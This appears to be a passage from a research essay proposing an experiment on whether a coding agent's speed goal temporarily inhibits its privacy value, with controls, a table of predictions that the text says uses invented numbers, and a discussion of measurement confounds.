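No study found so far has measured whether a value that an AI isn't pursuing drops below a neutral baseline during a task and then recovers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists inhibition among the abilities evaluators should test, but its framework deliberately covers what a system can do, not how it does it.

A direct test could use a coding agent whose focal goal is to make a program run faster and whose rival goal is to protect users' privacy. It would also need an unrelated value, such as politeness, to serve the same purpose as the control words in experiments on people. The researchers would need a separate measure of how active each value is, and evidence that changing this activity changes what the agent does. They could then proceed as follows.

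1. The agent does neutral work, such as sorting a list, and then reads a customer's record and a rude email. The researchers measure how active privacy and politeness become.
2. The agent starts speeding up the program and reads the same two items halfway through.
3. The agent finishes, and a message confirms that the program is now fast enough.
4. The agent goes back to neutral work and reads the items again at several points.

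Another copy of the agent would do only neutral work, to show how much the measurements change just because the text gets longer. If both values start at 10, the main explanations predict different results (the numbers are invented).

| Explanation | Privacy during the task | Politeness during the task | Privacy after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals compete without inhibition | 10 | 10 | 10 |
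| The focal goal dilutes everything else | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| The focal goal inhibits privacy, which recovers at once | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| The focal goal inhibits privacy, which recovers slowly | 7 | 10 | 8, then 10 |

The measure of privacy could mislead because a fainter signal need not mean a weaker goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that the location of an agent's goal became harder to read from its activity after the agent had reasoned about what to do. The agent may only have reorganised the information into a form more useful for choosing an action. To check, the researchers could strengthen the privacy signal by a fixed amount during the task and see whether the agent's behaviour changed as much as it did at baseline.

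The measure might also pick up the wording of the prompt. A pilot for *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a model represents the outcome of the option it rejects. This outcome always matched the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a program that only compared numbers could have identified it. Using the same record and email every time would reduce this risk in the privacy test.

To test whether commitment matters, the researchers would have to make the speed goal more important without mentioning privacy. The stronger instructions that Arike and colleagues used would not work because they told the agent to ignore the competing goal, so an agent that suppressed that goal might only be following the instructions.

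If privacy recovers slowly, the researchers should repeat the last measurement with all text about the task deleted. A language model with fixed connections computes its activity from the text in front of it, so privacy must return to its baseline once the text about the task is gone. The agent would then be more like Beth, whose notes and phone calls kept reactivating her exam goal, than like Clara, whose suppression outlasted her exams. An AI would resemble Clara only if the task left a lasting trace elsewhere, such as in notes the agent saved for itself or in connections that further training had changed.
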